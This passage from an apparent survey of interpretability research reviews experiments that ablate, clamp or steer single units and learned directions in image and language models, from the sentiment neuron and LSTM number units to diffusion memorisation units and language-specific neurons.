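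For 28 prompts, the list contained a single unit, and for two thirds of the exact copies it contained five or fewer. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, silencing the listed units lowered the median similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09. Silencing the same number of random units in the same layers lowered it only to 0.80. Two units, one associated with people and the other with podcast covers, were involved in 17% of the exact copies. Even silencing 750 units didn't noticeably reduce the quality of ordinary pictures.

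Hintersdorf and colleagues point out that these units trigger the copying, while other parts of the network carry it out. In *Finding DoRI*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) removed the units and found that other inputs could still make the model reproduce most of the images. The same procedure did not make it reproduce images it had never memorised, so the copies must have remained in the network. Different removal methods also picked inconsistent sets of weights for the same image. The units in *Finding NeMo* were necessary for copying in response to a particular prompt, but not for copying in general, much as the kitchen generator could draw windows without unit 314.

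A unit can also look important for one concept because it is important for all of them. *Continual Personalization for Diffusion Models* (2025) selected responsive neurons for different prompts and found that the selections overlapped heavily, evidently because many of these neurons serve image generation in general. The method therefore runs a varied set of other prompts, identifies the neurons they share and excludes those from the concept's list. Without this step, a list of units for dogs could include units used to draw anything. Masking neurons can still be fairly precise. *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (Zhang et al., 2025) used it to erase concepts from flow-matching models, which are closely related to diffusion models, without reducing overall performance.

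### From units to learned features

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 intervenes on directions instead of single units. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) does this because single neurons in diffusion models, as in other networks, often mix unrelated concepts. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to represent a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Each feature is a direction, so adjusting it changes many units together. The paper identifies features for gender and age and adjusts them to reduce social bias in the generated images.

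In *A Single Neuron Works*, He, Weng and colleagues (2025) prevent an image model from producing harmful content by altering one "neuron". Despite what the title suggests, this neuron is part of a sparse autoencoder trained on the text embedding, the list of numbers that represents the prompt. Their result shows that one learned direction in the text embedding can control a concept, but it isn't evidence about whether any unit of the image generator does.

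*D-Scope* (2026) applies the idea inside two diffusion transformers, which are diffusion models built from the same kind of layers as language models. It suppresses one feature for each of ten artistic styles, with eight kinds of object and five random starting points per style. For each prompt and starting noise, it generates three pictures: one with the matching feature suppressed, one with a mismatched feature suppressed, and one with no intervention. Suppressing a mismatched feature is a stricter control than suppressing random units, because it tests whether a loss of style is specific to the feature or would follow from suppressing any style feature. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces which earlier features feed into a given feature, then tests those paths by intervention.

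### A few very large channels

Researchers still intervene on native units in diffusion transformers, but the units that have attracted most attention are a handful of channels with far larger activations than the rest. These channels aren't selective for objects.

*Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues, 2026) set the largest channels to zero at every layer and every step in five recent models from the FLUX, Qwen-Image and SANA families. Image quality collapsed, and the pictures no longer matched their prompts well. Setting an equal number of the smallest channels to zero had little effect, but this is a weak control because zeroing a channel probably changes it much less if its average is already close to zero.

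Their second experiment doesn't have this problem. They generated two pictures from the same noise but with different prompts, and copied the 12 largest channels from the first run into the second. In the picture itself, they copied these channels only within the region of the main subject. The result moved towards the first prompt while keeping much of the second picture, so the channels must carry some information about content.

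Other studies contradict this. *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) compared the large activations across 1,000 prompts in Stable Diffusion 3 and found that the prompt's text hardly affected them. Their size depended mainly on how far denoising had progressed. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that disrupting these activations spoils fine detail but barely changes what a picture shows.

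Part of the conflict may come from which channels each study includes. Turri and colleagues take the 12 largest channels at each layer, which may include some that carry content alongside the few enormous ones. A channel can also have the same typical size for every prompt and still be stronger on the subject than on the background. In that case, comparing sizes across prompts would show no effect of the text, while copying the channel would copy the subject's layout. Copying a channel's average and its pattern across the picture in separate tests would show which of the two carries the content.

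## The sentiment unit in a character-level language model

Radford and colleagues changed the tone of generated text by controlling a single unit in their language model. When they held the unit at a positive value, the model wrote favourable product reviews, and when they held it at a negative value, it wrote complaints. GAN dissection, which came a year later, usually took twenty units to control one kind of object.

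The unit is selective for sentiment, meaning whether a text is favourable or unfavourable. The model only predicts the next byte, so this is concept selectivity rather than class selectivity.

### How the unit came to light

The model is a multiplicative LSTM. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network in which each unit has gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of its old value it keeps and how much new input it takes in. The multiplicative version uses a different rule to update its state for each possible input byte.

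Radford and colleagues trained a single layer of these units on 82 million reviews, or about 38 billion bytes. One pass through the data took a month on four graphics processors. They trained the model only to predict the next byte, without labels marking reviews as positive or negative. The final model scored 1.12 bits per byte, equivalent to giving the correct next byte a probability of about 46% every time.

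To find out what the model had learned, they ran it on labelled texts and recorded every unit's value at the end of each text, squashed to between −1 and 1. They then trained a logistic regression classifier on these values. The classifier gives each unit a weight, adds up the weighted values and labels the text positive if the total is high enough. Its accuracy on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews, was 91.8%, compared with 90.2% for the best earlier system.

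It also needed very few labels. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the company's announcement of the work, one version matched an older neural network after seeing 11 labelled sentences, where the older network had used 6,920. That version was trained with an L1 penalty, which charges the classifier for the size of its weights:

loss = classification loss + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₄₀₉₆|)

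The more common L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights instead. Suppose two units carry the same information and their weights must add up to 1. Under L2, putting all the weight on one unit gives a penalty of 1² = 1, while splitting it equally gives 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so the classifier spreads its weights out. Under L1, the penalty is 1 either way. If one unit is even slightly more useful, L1 favours giving it all the weight and the other exactly zero.

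OpenAI reports that the L1 classifier used surprisingly few units and that one of them predicted sentiment very well on its own. On IMDB film reviews, the unit's final values formed two clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units and 91.87% for a strong conventional classifier trained on labelled reviews.

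The small gap between 92.30% and 92.88% shows that the other 4,095 units add little once the classifier has the sentiment unit. Radford and colleagues inferred that almost all of the model's information about sentiment is in this one unit, but the gap would be just as small if many of the other units repeated the same information. The zeros in the L1 classifier are no better evidence, since L1 tends to drop units that duplicate a slightly better one.

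The unit's value is a running estimate of sentiment that changes as the model processes the text, with big jumps after words such as "best" or "horrendous" and often another at the end of a sentence. A text's last few words can therefore dominate the final state. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this by adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence. Accuracy with all the units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, barely better than guessing. On IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long, one added word hardly affected accuracy, but ten added words lowered it to 50.30%.

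### Holding the unit at +1 or −1

When the model generates text, each byte it produces becomes its next input. Praise in the text raises the sentiment unit's value, which may lead the model to produce more praise. Clamping the unit at a fixed value breaks this loop because the unit no longer responds to the generated text.

Radford and colleagues fixed the unit at +1 or −1 at every step while the model generated text. Fixing it only once would probably have had little effect, because a few words can quickly change the running estimate of sentiment.

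The paper includes five random samples for each setting. With the unit at +1, the model generated praise for a pair of trousers, a spare cord and a hammock, along with some near-nonsense about a newsletter. With the unit at −1, it generated a complaint about a blank package, calling it "a waste of time and money". But three of the five negative samples begin with something favourable. One opens with "Great little item" and then describes how hard the item is to attach to a crib.

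Radford and colleagues acknowledge that although all of their negative samples contained negative sentences, some also contained positive ones. They suggest this may be because the training data has over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

The same imbalance weakens the evidence from the positive samples. A model trained mostly on favourable reviews would presumably write mostly favourable reviews without clamping, so five favourable samples at +1 are weak evidence unless they are compared with samples from the unclamped model. The negative samples are much stronger evidence, because five complaints in a row would be unusual if the unit had no effect.

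The paper doesn't report how many reviews the model wrote at each setting, what share of them had the intended sentiment, or what happens when another unit is held at the same value. The experiment therefore supports, at least loosely, the claim that the unit is sufficient to control the sentiment of the text. The paper doesn't test whether the unit is necessary.

Two years later, *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (Adelani, Mai and colleagues, 2019) reported a success rate. The researchers gave several language models a real review as a starting text and checked whether the generated text had the same sentiment. One model was a multiplicative LSTM with 4,096 units, which they ran both normally and with its sentiment unit held at +1 or −1. Each model generated 20,000 reviews per dataset from 1,000 starting texts. They classified the results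 with a separate model that was about 96% accurate on real reviews.

| Model | Amazon: sentiment kept | Yelp: sentiment kept |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, unit left alone | 63.2% | 71.0% |
| LSTM, unit clamped | 70.7% | 70.1% |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned on reviews | 67.0% | 67.7% |

Clamping raised the rate by 7.5 points on Amazon reviews, about five times the standard error of the difference, but had no detectable effect on Yelp reviews of businesses. Adelani and colleagues attribute the gain on Amazon to the extra information about the intended sentiment, and report that the unclamped LSTM was already very good at restaurant reviews, which are common on Yelp.

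These effects are modest for something OpenAI called a "direct dial". If clamping always worked, the rate should have been close to the judge's 96%, but on Amazon clamping closed less than a quarter of the gap. Some of the shortfall may come from mixed reviews like those in the 2017 samples, which a classifier has to label either positive or negative. The LSTM was also a reimplementation, and its sentiment unit may have been weaker than the original. Adelani and colleagues don't separate positive from negative starting texts, so we can't tell from their figures whether the model was harder to push towards complaint than towards praise.

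Clamping didn't obviously damage the writing. Volunteers rated the clamped model's Amazon reviews slightly more fluent than the unclamped model's (3.47 versus 3.21 on a five-point scale) and its Yelp reviews slightly less fluent (2.88 versus 3.04).

### Retrained models and the question of why

Radford and colleagues trained a second model that differed from the first only in a technical detail of how it stored its weights. Its best single unit classified IMDB reviews with 92.42% accuracy, compared with 92.30% for the first model's. This makes it less likely that the first unit was an accident of training.

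Puri, Kirby and colleagues (2018) repeated the training in *Large Scale Language Modeling*, using 128 processors to cut the time for a model of the same size from a month to a few hours. Versions trained for up to three passes through the data scored between 90.1% and 91.2% on SST and between 90.4% and 92.7% on IMDB, close to the original. Those scores used all the units, so they show that information about sentiment reappears after retraining, but not that it is concentrated in one unit.

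Donnelly and Roegiest examined the individual weights and found that in their own retrained model, as in the original, one unit had a far stronger link to sentiment than the rest. Its value was low for positive text and high for negative text, the reverse of the 2017 unit. They report the same reversal in the version released by NVIDIA, Puri and colleagues' company. An LSTM behaves the same if a unit's sign is flipped along with the signs of the weights leading into and out of it, so training does not favour either sign.

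The unit seems to need a lot of text. In the bachelor's thesis *Finding Semantic Units in Deep Language Models*, Denk (2018) trained ordinary LSTMs on smaller samples of the Amazon data. No sentiment unit appeared with 200,000 reviews, but one did with 20 million. Since this was an ordinary LSTM, the multiplicative design is not essential. The same procedure gave mixed results for spam emails and found no unit for the mood of song lyrics, though the lyrics model was trained on only 57,650 songs.

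Radford and colleagues call it an open question why the network puts sentiment in a single unit, and they offer two guesses. One is that sentiment is very useful for predicting the text of reviews. If a review starts out angry, a model that tracks sentiment can give "refund" a higher probability than "recommend" for hundreds of bytes afterward. This explains why the model would track sentiment, but not why it would use a single unit.

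Their other guess is about the LSTM's arithmetic. At each step t, the cell state c, the long-term part of the network's memory, changes as follows:

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t−1) + i_t ⊙ u_t

Here u is the proposed new content, f and i are the gates for keeping old values and admitting new ones, and ⊙ means that each unit is multiplied by its own gate. A unit whose f is 1 and whose i is 0 keeps its value exactly, whatever the other units do. Keeping a mixture of two units constant requires the right gate values in both units. A single unit may therefore be the simplest place to store information that has to last. This resembles the earlier argument for singling out individual units in ReLU layers.

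Gates alone evidently don't force a network to store sentiment in a single unit. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) describes recurrent networks, including one of another gated type, that Maheswaranathan and colleagues had trained to classify the sentiment of reviews. These networks stored their running estimate of sentiment as a position along a line through the space of activations. Favourable and unfavourable words moved the state in opposite directions along this line. The sentiment unit behaves much the same way, except that the line need not follow one unit's axis. The comparison is imperfect because those networks only had to work out sentiment. The review-writing model also had to keep track of spelling, grammar and subject matter, so storing sentiment separately was more useful.

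### Deleting the unit from a classifier

Donnelly and Roegiest tested the claim that one unit holds nearly all the information about sentiment. Using the weights Radford and colleagues released, they trained classifiers on all the units, on all except the sentiment unit, and on the sentiment unit alone. They used four datasets: SST, IMDB, a set of short film reviews (MR) and a set of product reviews (CR).

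| Units given to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| The sentiment unit alone | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Deleting the sentiment unit barely changed accuracy, which fell by 0.5 to 0.7 points on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, SST, accuracy rose slightly, a gain of about two correct sentences out of roughly 1,900. This is better read as no change, although Donnelly and Roegiest take it as a sign that the unit can hinder a classifier.

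The bottom row is also a problem for the 2017 claim. On IMDB the unit alone comes within a point of the full set, much as Radford and colleagues had found. On the other three datasets, which consist of short texts, it trails by about three points, which on SST means roughly 40% more mistakes. The 2017 paper compared the unit with the full set only on IMDB, where the unit comes closest to matching it.

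Donnelly and Roegiest then drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units and trained a classifier on each. Most of these classifiers were more accurate on SST than the sentiment unit alone. A random set of 100 has a 2.4% chance of including the sentiment unit, so nearly all of the sets excluded it. A few other single units also came close to it in accuracy. Information about sentiment is spread widely through the network, and the claim that one unit holds almost all of it is wrong.

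This experiment doesn't undermine the clamping result, because Donnelly and Roegiest didn't test any text that the model wrote. For each row of the table, they trained a new classifier on the remaining units, and such a classifier can find information that the language model itself never uses. A later section discusses this general weakness of retraining.

They deleted the unit's final value from the classifier's inputs, but the unit had been working normally while the model read the review, so this was not an ablation in the sense used here. In a recurrent network, each unit's value can affect every other unit at the next step. By the end of a review, the sentiment unit had had hundreds of chances to affect the other 4,095 units, and some of the sentiment information the new classifiers found in them may have come from it. The other units may also have computed sentiment independently. The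 table can't distinguish between these possibilities.

One could distinguish them by holding the unit at zero while the model reads, then testing what the other units contain. To test whether the model needs the unit for writing, one could give the model the first half of an angry review, then hold the unit at zero and count how often the second half is still angry. If the text stayed angry, the unit would be a sufficient but unnecessary cause, like unit A in the example where either of two units could produce a tree. Neither the 2017 paper nor the 2019 one includes these tests.

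### Sentiment as a direction in later models

The transformers behind later language models give every token (a word or part of a word) its own list of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer reads these lists and adds to them. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found that sentiment in the residual stream lies along a direction whose weight is spread over many entries instead of concentrated in one or two. They had expected this, since the residual stream has no gates or ReLUs acting on each entry separately.

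The simplest of the five methods for finding the direction used short made-up film reviews. It took the average of the residual stream over positive adjectives, such as "incredible", and subtracted the average over negative ones, such as "horrible". The five methods gave similar directions. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine similarity between any two was between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means the directions are identical and unrelated directions score close to 0.

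To test whether the direction affects the model's answers, Tigges and colleagues swapped the sentiment of one text into another. If a holds the activations for a negative review, a′ holds those for a matching positive review, and d is the direction scaled to length 1, then

new activations = a − (a · d)d + (a′ · d)d

In the earlier example, activations of (5, 2, 10) had a value of 11 along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). If the other text has a value of 1, the swap subtracts 10 times the direction and leaves (−1, 2, 2). The part of the activations at right angles to the direction doesn't change.

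In the language model Pythia-1.4b, swapping activations along the best direction in a single layer reversed the model's sentiment classification on every made-up review and on 53.5% of real SST phrases. Random directions reversed at most 0.6%. But the best direction came from a method that searches for the largest effect on the model's answers. The direction given by a simple difference of averages reversed 81.8% of the made-up reviews and only 17.4% of the SST phrases. A direction can separate positive from negative words quite well and still have a fairly weak effect on the model's answers.

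The ablation is more informative, because nobody ran this kind of test on the sentiment unit. Tigges and colleagues took SST reviews that Pythia-2.8b had classified correctly and removed the direction from every token at every layer while the model processed them. They used the model's own answers rather than training a new classifier. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one point. The model evidently depends on this direction when it classifies reviews, though the remaining 12 points above chance suggest that it also uses other information.

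Nearly half of that loss came from punctuation. Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%. The model seems to collect a phrase's sentiment at the comma that follows it and read it from there later, which resembles the jumps in the 2017 unit's value at the ends of sentences.

Tigges and colleagues also tested generated text, in an experiment close to the original clamping one. They gave the model an enthusiastic film review to continue and added increasingly large negative multiples of the direction to its first layer. The continuations grew steadily more negative and stayed fairly coherent. As in 2017, the evidence consists of sample texts. They also wonder whether they found one sentiment direction or just the main component of several related ones. A later, peer-reviewed version, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024),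 extended the findings to Gemma, Qwen and StableLM models.

Later work has moved from sentiment to specific emotions, for which one direction is often not enough. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) steered language models towards emotions such as sadness, anger and fear, and varied the number of dimensions it could adjust. Success generally improved with more dimensions and peaked at around 20, where it was nearly perfect in every setting tested. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) steers the model along directions found by classifiers that tell pairs of emotions apart, on the reasoning that a direction separating two emotions should also be able to shift the model's output between them.

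*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) found limits to that reasoning in a diffusion language model, which starts from masked text and fills it in over many steps. The experiment adjusted 50 features in each of three neighbouring layers and generated 512 texts at each strength of adjustment. The 2017 paper gave no success rate, but here the share of positive texts ranged from 1.8% to 76.0% when the changes were made in layers 5 to 7. Changes in layers 9 to 11 had less effect, with a range of 2.9% to 62.7%, even though classifiers could read sentiment most accurately from layers 8 to 11. The paper attributes this difference to earlier changes passing through more layers, which amplify them.

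Recent designs also control better for the size of an intervention. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) scales all of its directions to the same length before adding them. It measures how far each one moves the sentiment margin, the log-probability of a positive answer minus that of a negative one. The response is half the difference between the margin after adding a direction and the margin after subtracting it, so margins of 1.5 and −0.5 give a response of 1.0. For ablation, it compares interventions that change the activations by equal amounts, so a larger effect can't be due only to a larger change. Clamping a unit at +1 doesn't control for size in this way, because the size of the change depends on the unit's original value.

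## Grammar, language and other single units in text models

Since the discovery of the sentiment unit, researchers have found other units in text models that control one property of the output, and some of their experiments have better controls than the original clamping experiment. The clearest cases in recurrent networks involve single units, while most of the measured effects in transformers come from sets of tens or hundreds of units. Some promising-looking sets in transformers had almost no effect when researchers changed them.

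### Two units that carry singular and plural

An English verb has to agree with its subject, as in "the boy greets" and "the boys greet". In "the boys near the car greet", a model must store the information that the subject is plural while it processes the singular noun "car". *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) studied how an LSTM does this. The network had two layers of 650 units and had learned to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. An answer counted as correct if the model gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%.

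They set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn. Two units in the second layer stood out. Removing unit 988 did serious harm only when the subject was singular, and removing unit 776 did so only when the subject was plural.

| Example sentence | Unit removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy openly and deliberately greets | 988 | 98.7% | 82.0% |
| The boys openly and deliberately greet | 776 | 99.3% | 79.2% |
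| The boy near the cars greets | 988 | 87.2% | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car greet | 776 | 92.0% | 48.0% |
| The boys near the cars greet | 776 | 99.0% | 78.3% |

Each row covers 600 sentences, so the standard error is at most about two percentage points. Picking the worst of 1,300 units can't explain losses of 30 or 40 points. The main findings also held in networks trained from other random starting weights.

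No single ablation impaired agreement in shorter sentences such as "the boy greets the guy", even with one or two adverbs before the verb. For these, the network can also use ten other units in the same layer, which encode whether the most recent noun is singular or plural, whatever its role in the sentence. When Lakretz and colleagues removed all ten, accuracy on the shorter sentences fell significantly further than it did for 1,000 random sets of the same size. In "the boy near the cars greets", the most recent noun is "cars", so these short-range units push the network towards the plural verb, and it depends on unit 988 to get the agreement right.

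The two long-range units fit Radford and colleagues' guess that an LSTM's gates make a single unit a good place to store lasting information. Each unit stores the subject's grammatical number, then keeps that value and mostly blocks new input until the verb.

Another unit, 1150, seems to control the timing. It is active from the subject to the verb in many kinds of sentence, and it has unusually strong connections to the gates of both number units, with the right signs to keep those units' values steady. Lakretz and colleagues found it in a small group of units whose activity helped predict how deeply each word was embedded in the sentence's grammar. Removing the whole group hurt agreement across an intervening noun more than removing random sets of units did, although one of the five tests fell just short of significance. When they removed units one at a time, unit 1150 didn't stand out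 as the two number units did, so the evidence for its role is its activity and its connections.

### Changing the tense of a translation

Anthony Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, tried to control translations by forcing units to chosen values. (This is a different Bau from the one who worked on network dissection.) Their systems had an LSTM encoder that read an English sentence and an LSTM decoder that wrote the translation. For each encoder unit, they measured how well its activation on an English word predicted a property of the translated word, such as its tense. They then forced the most predictive units to

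new value = μ_from + β × (μ_from − μ_to)

Here μ_from and μ_to are the unit's average activations for the original and the desired property. If a unit averages −0.4 for the past tense and 0.4 for the present, a β of −1 sets its activation to 0.4, while a β of −2 sets it to 1.2, above the present-tense average.

A single unit was enough to change tense in many English-to-Spanish translations.

| Change attempted | Verbs | Desired tense | Original tense | No tensed word |
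|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1,225 | 67% | 7% | 25% |
| Present to past | 3,235 | 49% | 8% | 42% |

The remaining 1% of cases contained both tenses. Bau and colleagues call the loss of tense a partial success, but it could equally be a sign of damage. At the best setting, overall translation quality fell by about 2 points on BLEU, a standard 100-point measure of overlap with human translations.

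Other properties were harder to control. Forcing five units at once changed singular to plural or the reverse at most 37% of the time, and changed grammatical gender at most 21% of the time. Forcing more units didn't help. Stronger forcing also produced nonsense. "The interested parties", normally translated into Spanish as a plural phrase, became "Gran útil", which is singular but means roughly "great useful".

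Some of the paper's examples in other languages required setting the unit to extreme values. An LSTM unit's output normally lies between −1 and 1, but changing a past-tense verb to the present required a value of 10 in Arabic, −20 in French and −50 in Chinese, which doesn't usually mark tense on verbs. These examples show that the decoder responds to the unit, but the network would never produce such values on its own. The paper also reports no test in which unrelated units were set to equally extreme values.

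Much the same team asked whether units informative about grammar matter for translation in general. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier to predict each word's part of speech from a translation model's activations, and ranked the units by the classifier's weights. They also ranked the units without grammatical labels, by how closely each unit's activity matched that of some unit in a separately trained model. Dravid and colleagues later used a similar idea to find Rosetta Neurons.

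Setting the top 50 units of the second ranking (2.5% of the total) to zero lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 BLEU points, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by 0.5. Removing units in order of their grammatical relevance did less damage than removing them from the top of the second ranking, but more than removing them from the bottom. Removing units ranked by meaning instead of part of speech did slightly more damage than using the grammatical ranking.

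This result resembles the one Morcos and colleagues reported for image classifiers, and it has the same limitation, because BLEU scores all the words in the test set together. Dalvi and colleagues counted how many units it took to make up a quarter of the classifier's weight for each kind of word. It took only a couple for the names of months, but dozens for nouns and verbs. Losing the month units could ruin the translation of dates while barely changing the overall score, but the paper doesn't report separate scores for each kind of word.

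The classifier also made the information look more concentrated than it was. With only its top 10% of units left on, it labelled 69.8% of English words correctly, compared with 15.8% for the bottom 10%. But when Dalvi and colleagues trained new classifiers on each group, the scores were 89.1% and 80.6%, not far below the 93.5% for all units. The low-ranked units held much of the same information, but the original classifier had learned to rely on others.

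### Tracing a computation through a transformer's neurons

Each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward block that expands the residual stream into a much longer list of numbers, applies a function to each number separately, and adds a weighted mixture of the results back to the stream. Researchers usually call these intermediate numbers the transformer's neurons. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 14,336 of them in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in total.

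Many researchers had concluded that these neurons were too muddled to study and turned to learned features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons can work about as well. They looked for circuits, which are small sets of neurons that together account for a behaviour. They began with subject-verb agreement, the same task Lakretz and colleagues used.

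To choose the neurons, they compared sentences that differ only in the subject's number, such as "the parents" and "the parent". They estimated each neuron's influence by multiplying the change in its activation by the model's sensitivity to that neuron. The output they measured, m, was the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. They then tested the highest-ranked neurons on 40 new pairs for each type of sentence, using

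faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the whole model − m with nothing)

"Only the circuit" means that every neuron outside the circuit is held at its average activation, and "nothing" means that every neuron is. If m is 4 for the whole model, 0 with nothing and 3.8 with only the circuit, faithfulness is 0.95. Completeness is calculated the same way, except that the first term uses the model without the circuit, and it should be close to 0.

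About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both scores, so they were nearly sufficient for agreement when the other neurons stayed at their averages, and nearly necessary as a group. The count treats the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two, so there may be fewer distinct neurons. The count is still far higher than the two long-range units in the LSTM. One likely reason is that a transformer's attention layers can access the subject directly, so the network doesn't have to store whether the subject is singular or plural in a protected unit for several words.

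The strongest evidence for a single neuron comes from a second task, in which Arora and colleagues asked a chat-trained version of the model to name the capital of the state containing a given city. For Dallas, the model has to identify Texas and then Austin. Their method picked out 257 neurons for this question. The researchers selected 23 of them by hand, using automatically written descriptions of what each neuron responds to, and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "state" and "say a capital".

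They multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in ways that fit the labels. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the "state" group didn't alter the top answer, even though its neurons ranked highly and had apt descriptions. These results come from one question, and the researchers chose a single factor for each group, so the experiment illustrates the method more than it measures an effect.

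They then tested one "say a capital" neuron on all 50 questions in their dataset. By scaling its activation between zero and twice its normal value, they could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in more than half of cases. That is a large effect for one of 459,000 neurons, and it suggests that the model still worked out the state but no longer took the last step from the state to its capital. The neuron had the highest estimated influence in its group, so it isn't typical. In the main experiment, they also didn't compare the effect with that of scaling other equally active neurons.

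According to the survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021), Dai and colleagues (2021) had earlier proposed that transformers store facts in their feed-forward neurons. They used integrated gradients to find the neurons that contributed most to a given fact. Suppressing these "knowledge neurons" was meant to stop the model from stating the fact. Sajjad and colleagues point out that such methods find neurons that matter to an answer but don't reveal what those neurons represent. Arora and colleagues partly fill that gap by estimating neurons' influence, describing each neuron and testing what happens when it changes. Their results also suggest that recalling even a simple fact can involve several steps, with different neurons for each.

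The right comparison depends on which part of a transformer the units come from. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) zeroed units selected for grammar and compared them with five random draws of units on a test of telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Removing random units from the attention and feed-forward layers together consistently lowered accuracy by less than 1%. Accuracy was more sensitive to removing random entries of the hidden state, the list of numbers passed from layer to layer, especially in late layers. A drop of a few points could therefore be meaningful for attention and feed-forward units but ordinary for hidden-state entries.

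### Neurons tied to one language

Models trained on many languages contain neurons that are active mainly for one of them. A common way to find these neurons, which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024, records how often each neuron has a positive activation in each language. It turns these rates into shares p that add up to 1, and computes their entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Suppose a neuron is active on 40% of French tokens and on 1% of tokens in each of English, German and Hindi. Dividing each rate by their sum gives shares of 0.93 for French and 0.023 for each of the others, so the entropy H is 0.48 bits. A neuron equally active in all four languages scores 2 bits, so lower entropy means higher selectivity for a language.

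Tang and colleagues found that switching off such neurons made a model worse at the language in question. Later results have been less favorable to the method. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) describes the original effects as changes of less than one unit of perplexity, which is the number of equally likely next tokens the model is in effect choosing between. It also cites an experiment by Le and Li (2026), in which neurons chosen by entropy scored close to zero on a measure of whether removing them harms one language in particular.

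One response has been to choose neurons by how much damage intervening on them does. *CRANE* (2026) counts a set of neurons as language-specific only if intervening on it harms that language disproportionately. This makes the claim causal by definition, but the definition no longer requires the neurons to respond selectively, so a large effect gives little evidence about whether selective neurons matter. *Decodable But Not Detachable* also selects neurons causally and reports much larger effects. Removing a language's neurons raised the loss on that language by 1.82 to 3.37 nats, which means that the typical probability of the correct next token fell to between a sixth and a twenty-ninth of its former value.

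Another response has been to measure selectivity better. Counting only positive activations loses information, since the activation functions in many current models let small negative values through. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the full range of a neuron's activations between each pair of languages and groups languages by how much their ranges overlap. In two models and on two sets of text not used for selection, the neurons it chose did up to 4.9 times as much damage to the target language per neuron, while performance on the other languages held up. This is fairly direct evidence that selectivity can predict a specific effect in a transformer, and that the earlier weakness was partly due to the measure. However, 4.9 is the best case, and a per-neuron rate can be high because few neurons were chosen.

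*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) compared two groups of neurons. One group stayed tied to a language when the words were shuffled, and the other was tied to a language only when the words were in their normal order. The study set each group to zero in two Llama models and compared the damage with that from zeroing random sets of the same size, on 100 sentences per language.

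Removing the neurons that still looked language-specific after shuffling did substantially more damage than removing random ones. The effect was largest for Hindi in the smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, where perplexity rose to nearly 2.8 times its normal level and the model's spelling broke down. Perplexity rose by over 1,900, which suggests either that the intact model was very poor at predicting these Hindi sentences or that a few sentences dominate the average. Removing the neurons that depended on word order had weaker effects. In English and French, it lowered perplexity, so the model predicted the text slightly better without neurons that had looked specific to those languages.

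### Neurons that predict false answers

A language model hallucinates when it states something false as though it were true. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that signal this in six models. They asked each model trivia questions ten times over and kept 1,000 that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For the words that made up the answer, they measured

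contribution = size of the neuron's addition to its layer's output / size of the layer's whole output

They then trained a classifier with an L1 penalty and kept the neurons whose contribution was associated with false answers. These made up 0.01 to 0.35 per thousand neurons, and there were roughly ten of them in Llama 3.1 8B.

The neurons could be used to detect false answers. In Mistral-7B, for instance, accuracy on new trivia questions was 78.4%, compared with 61.7% for the same number of random neurons. This didn't always work on other kinds of questions. With the Llama 3.1 8B neurons, accuracy on questions about things that don't exist was only 43.1%, which is worse than guessing.

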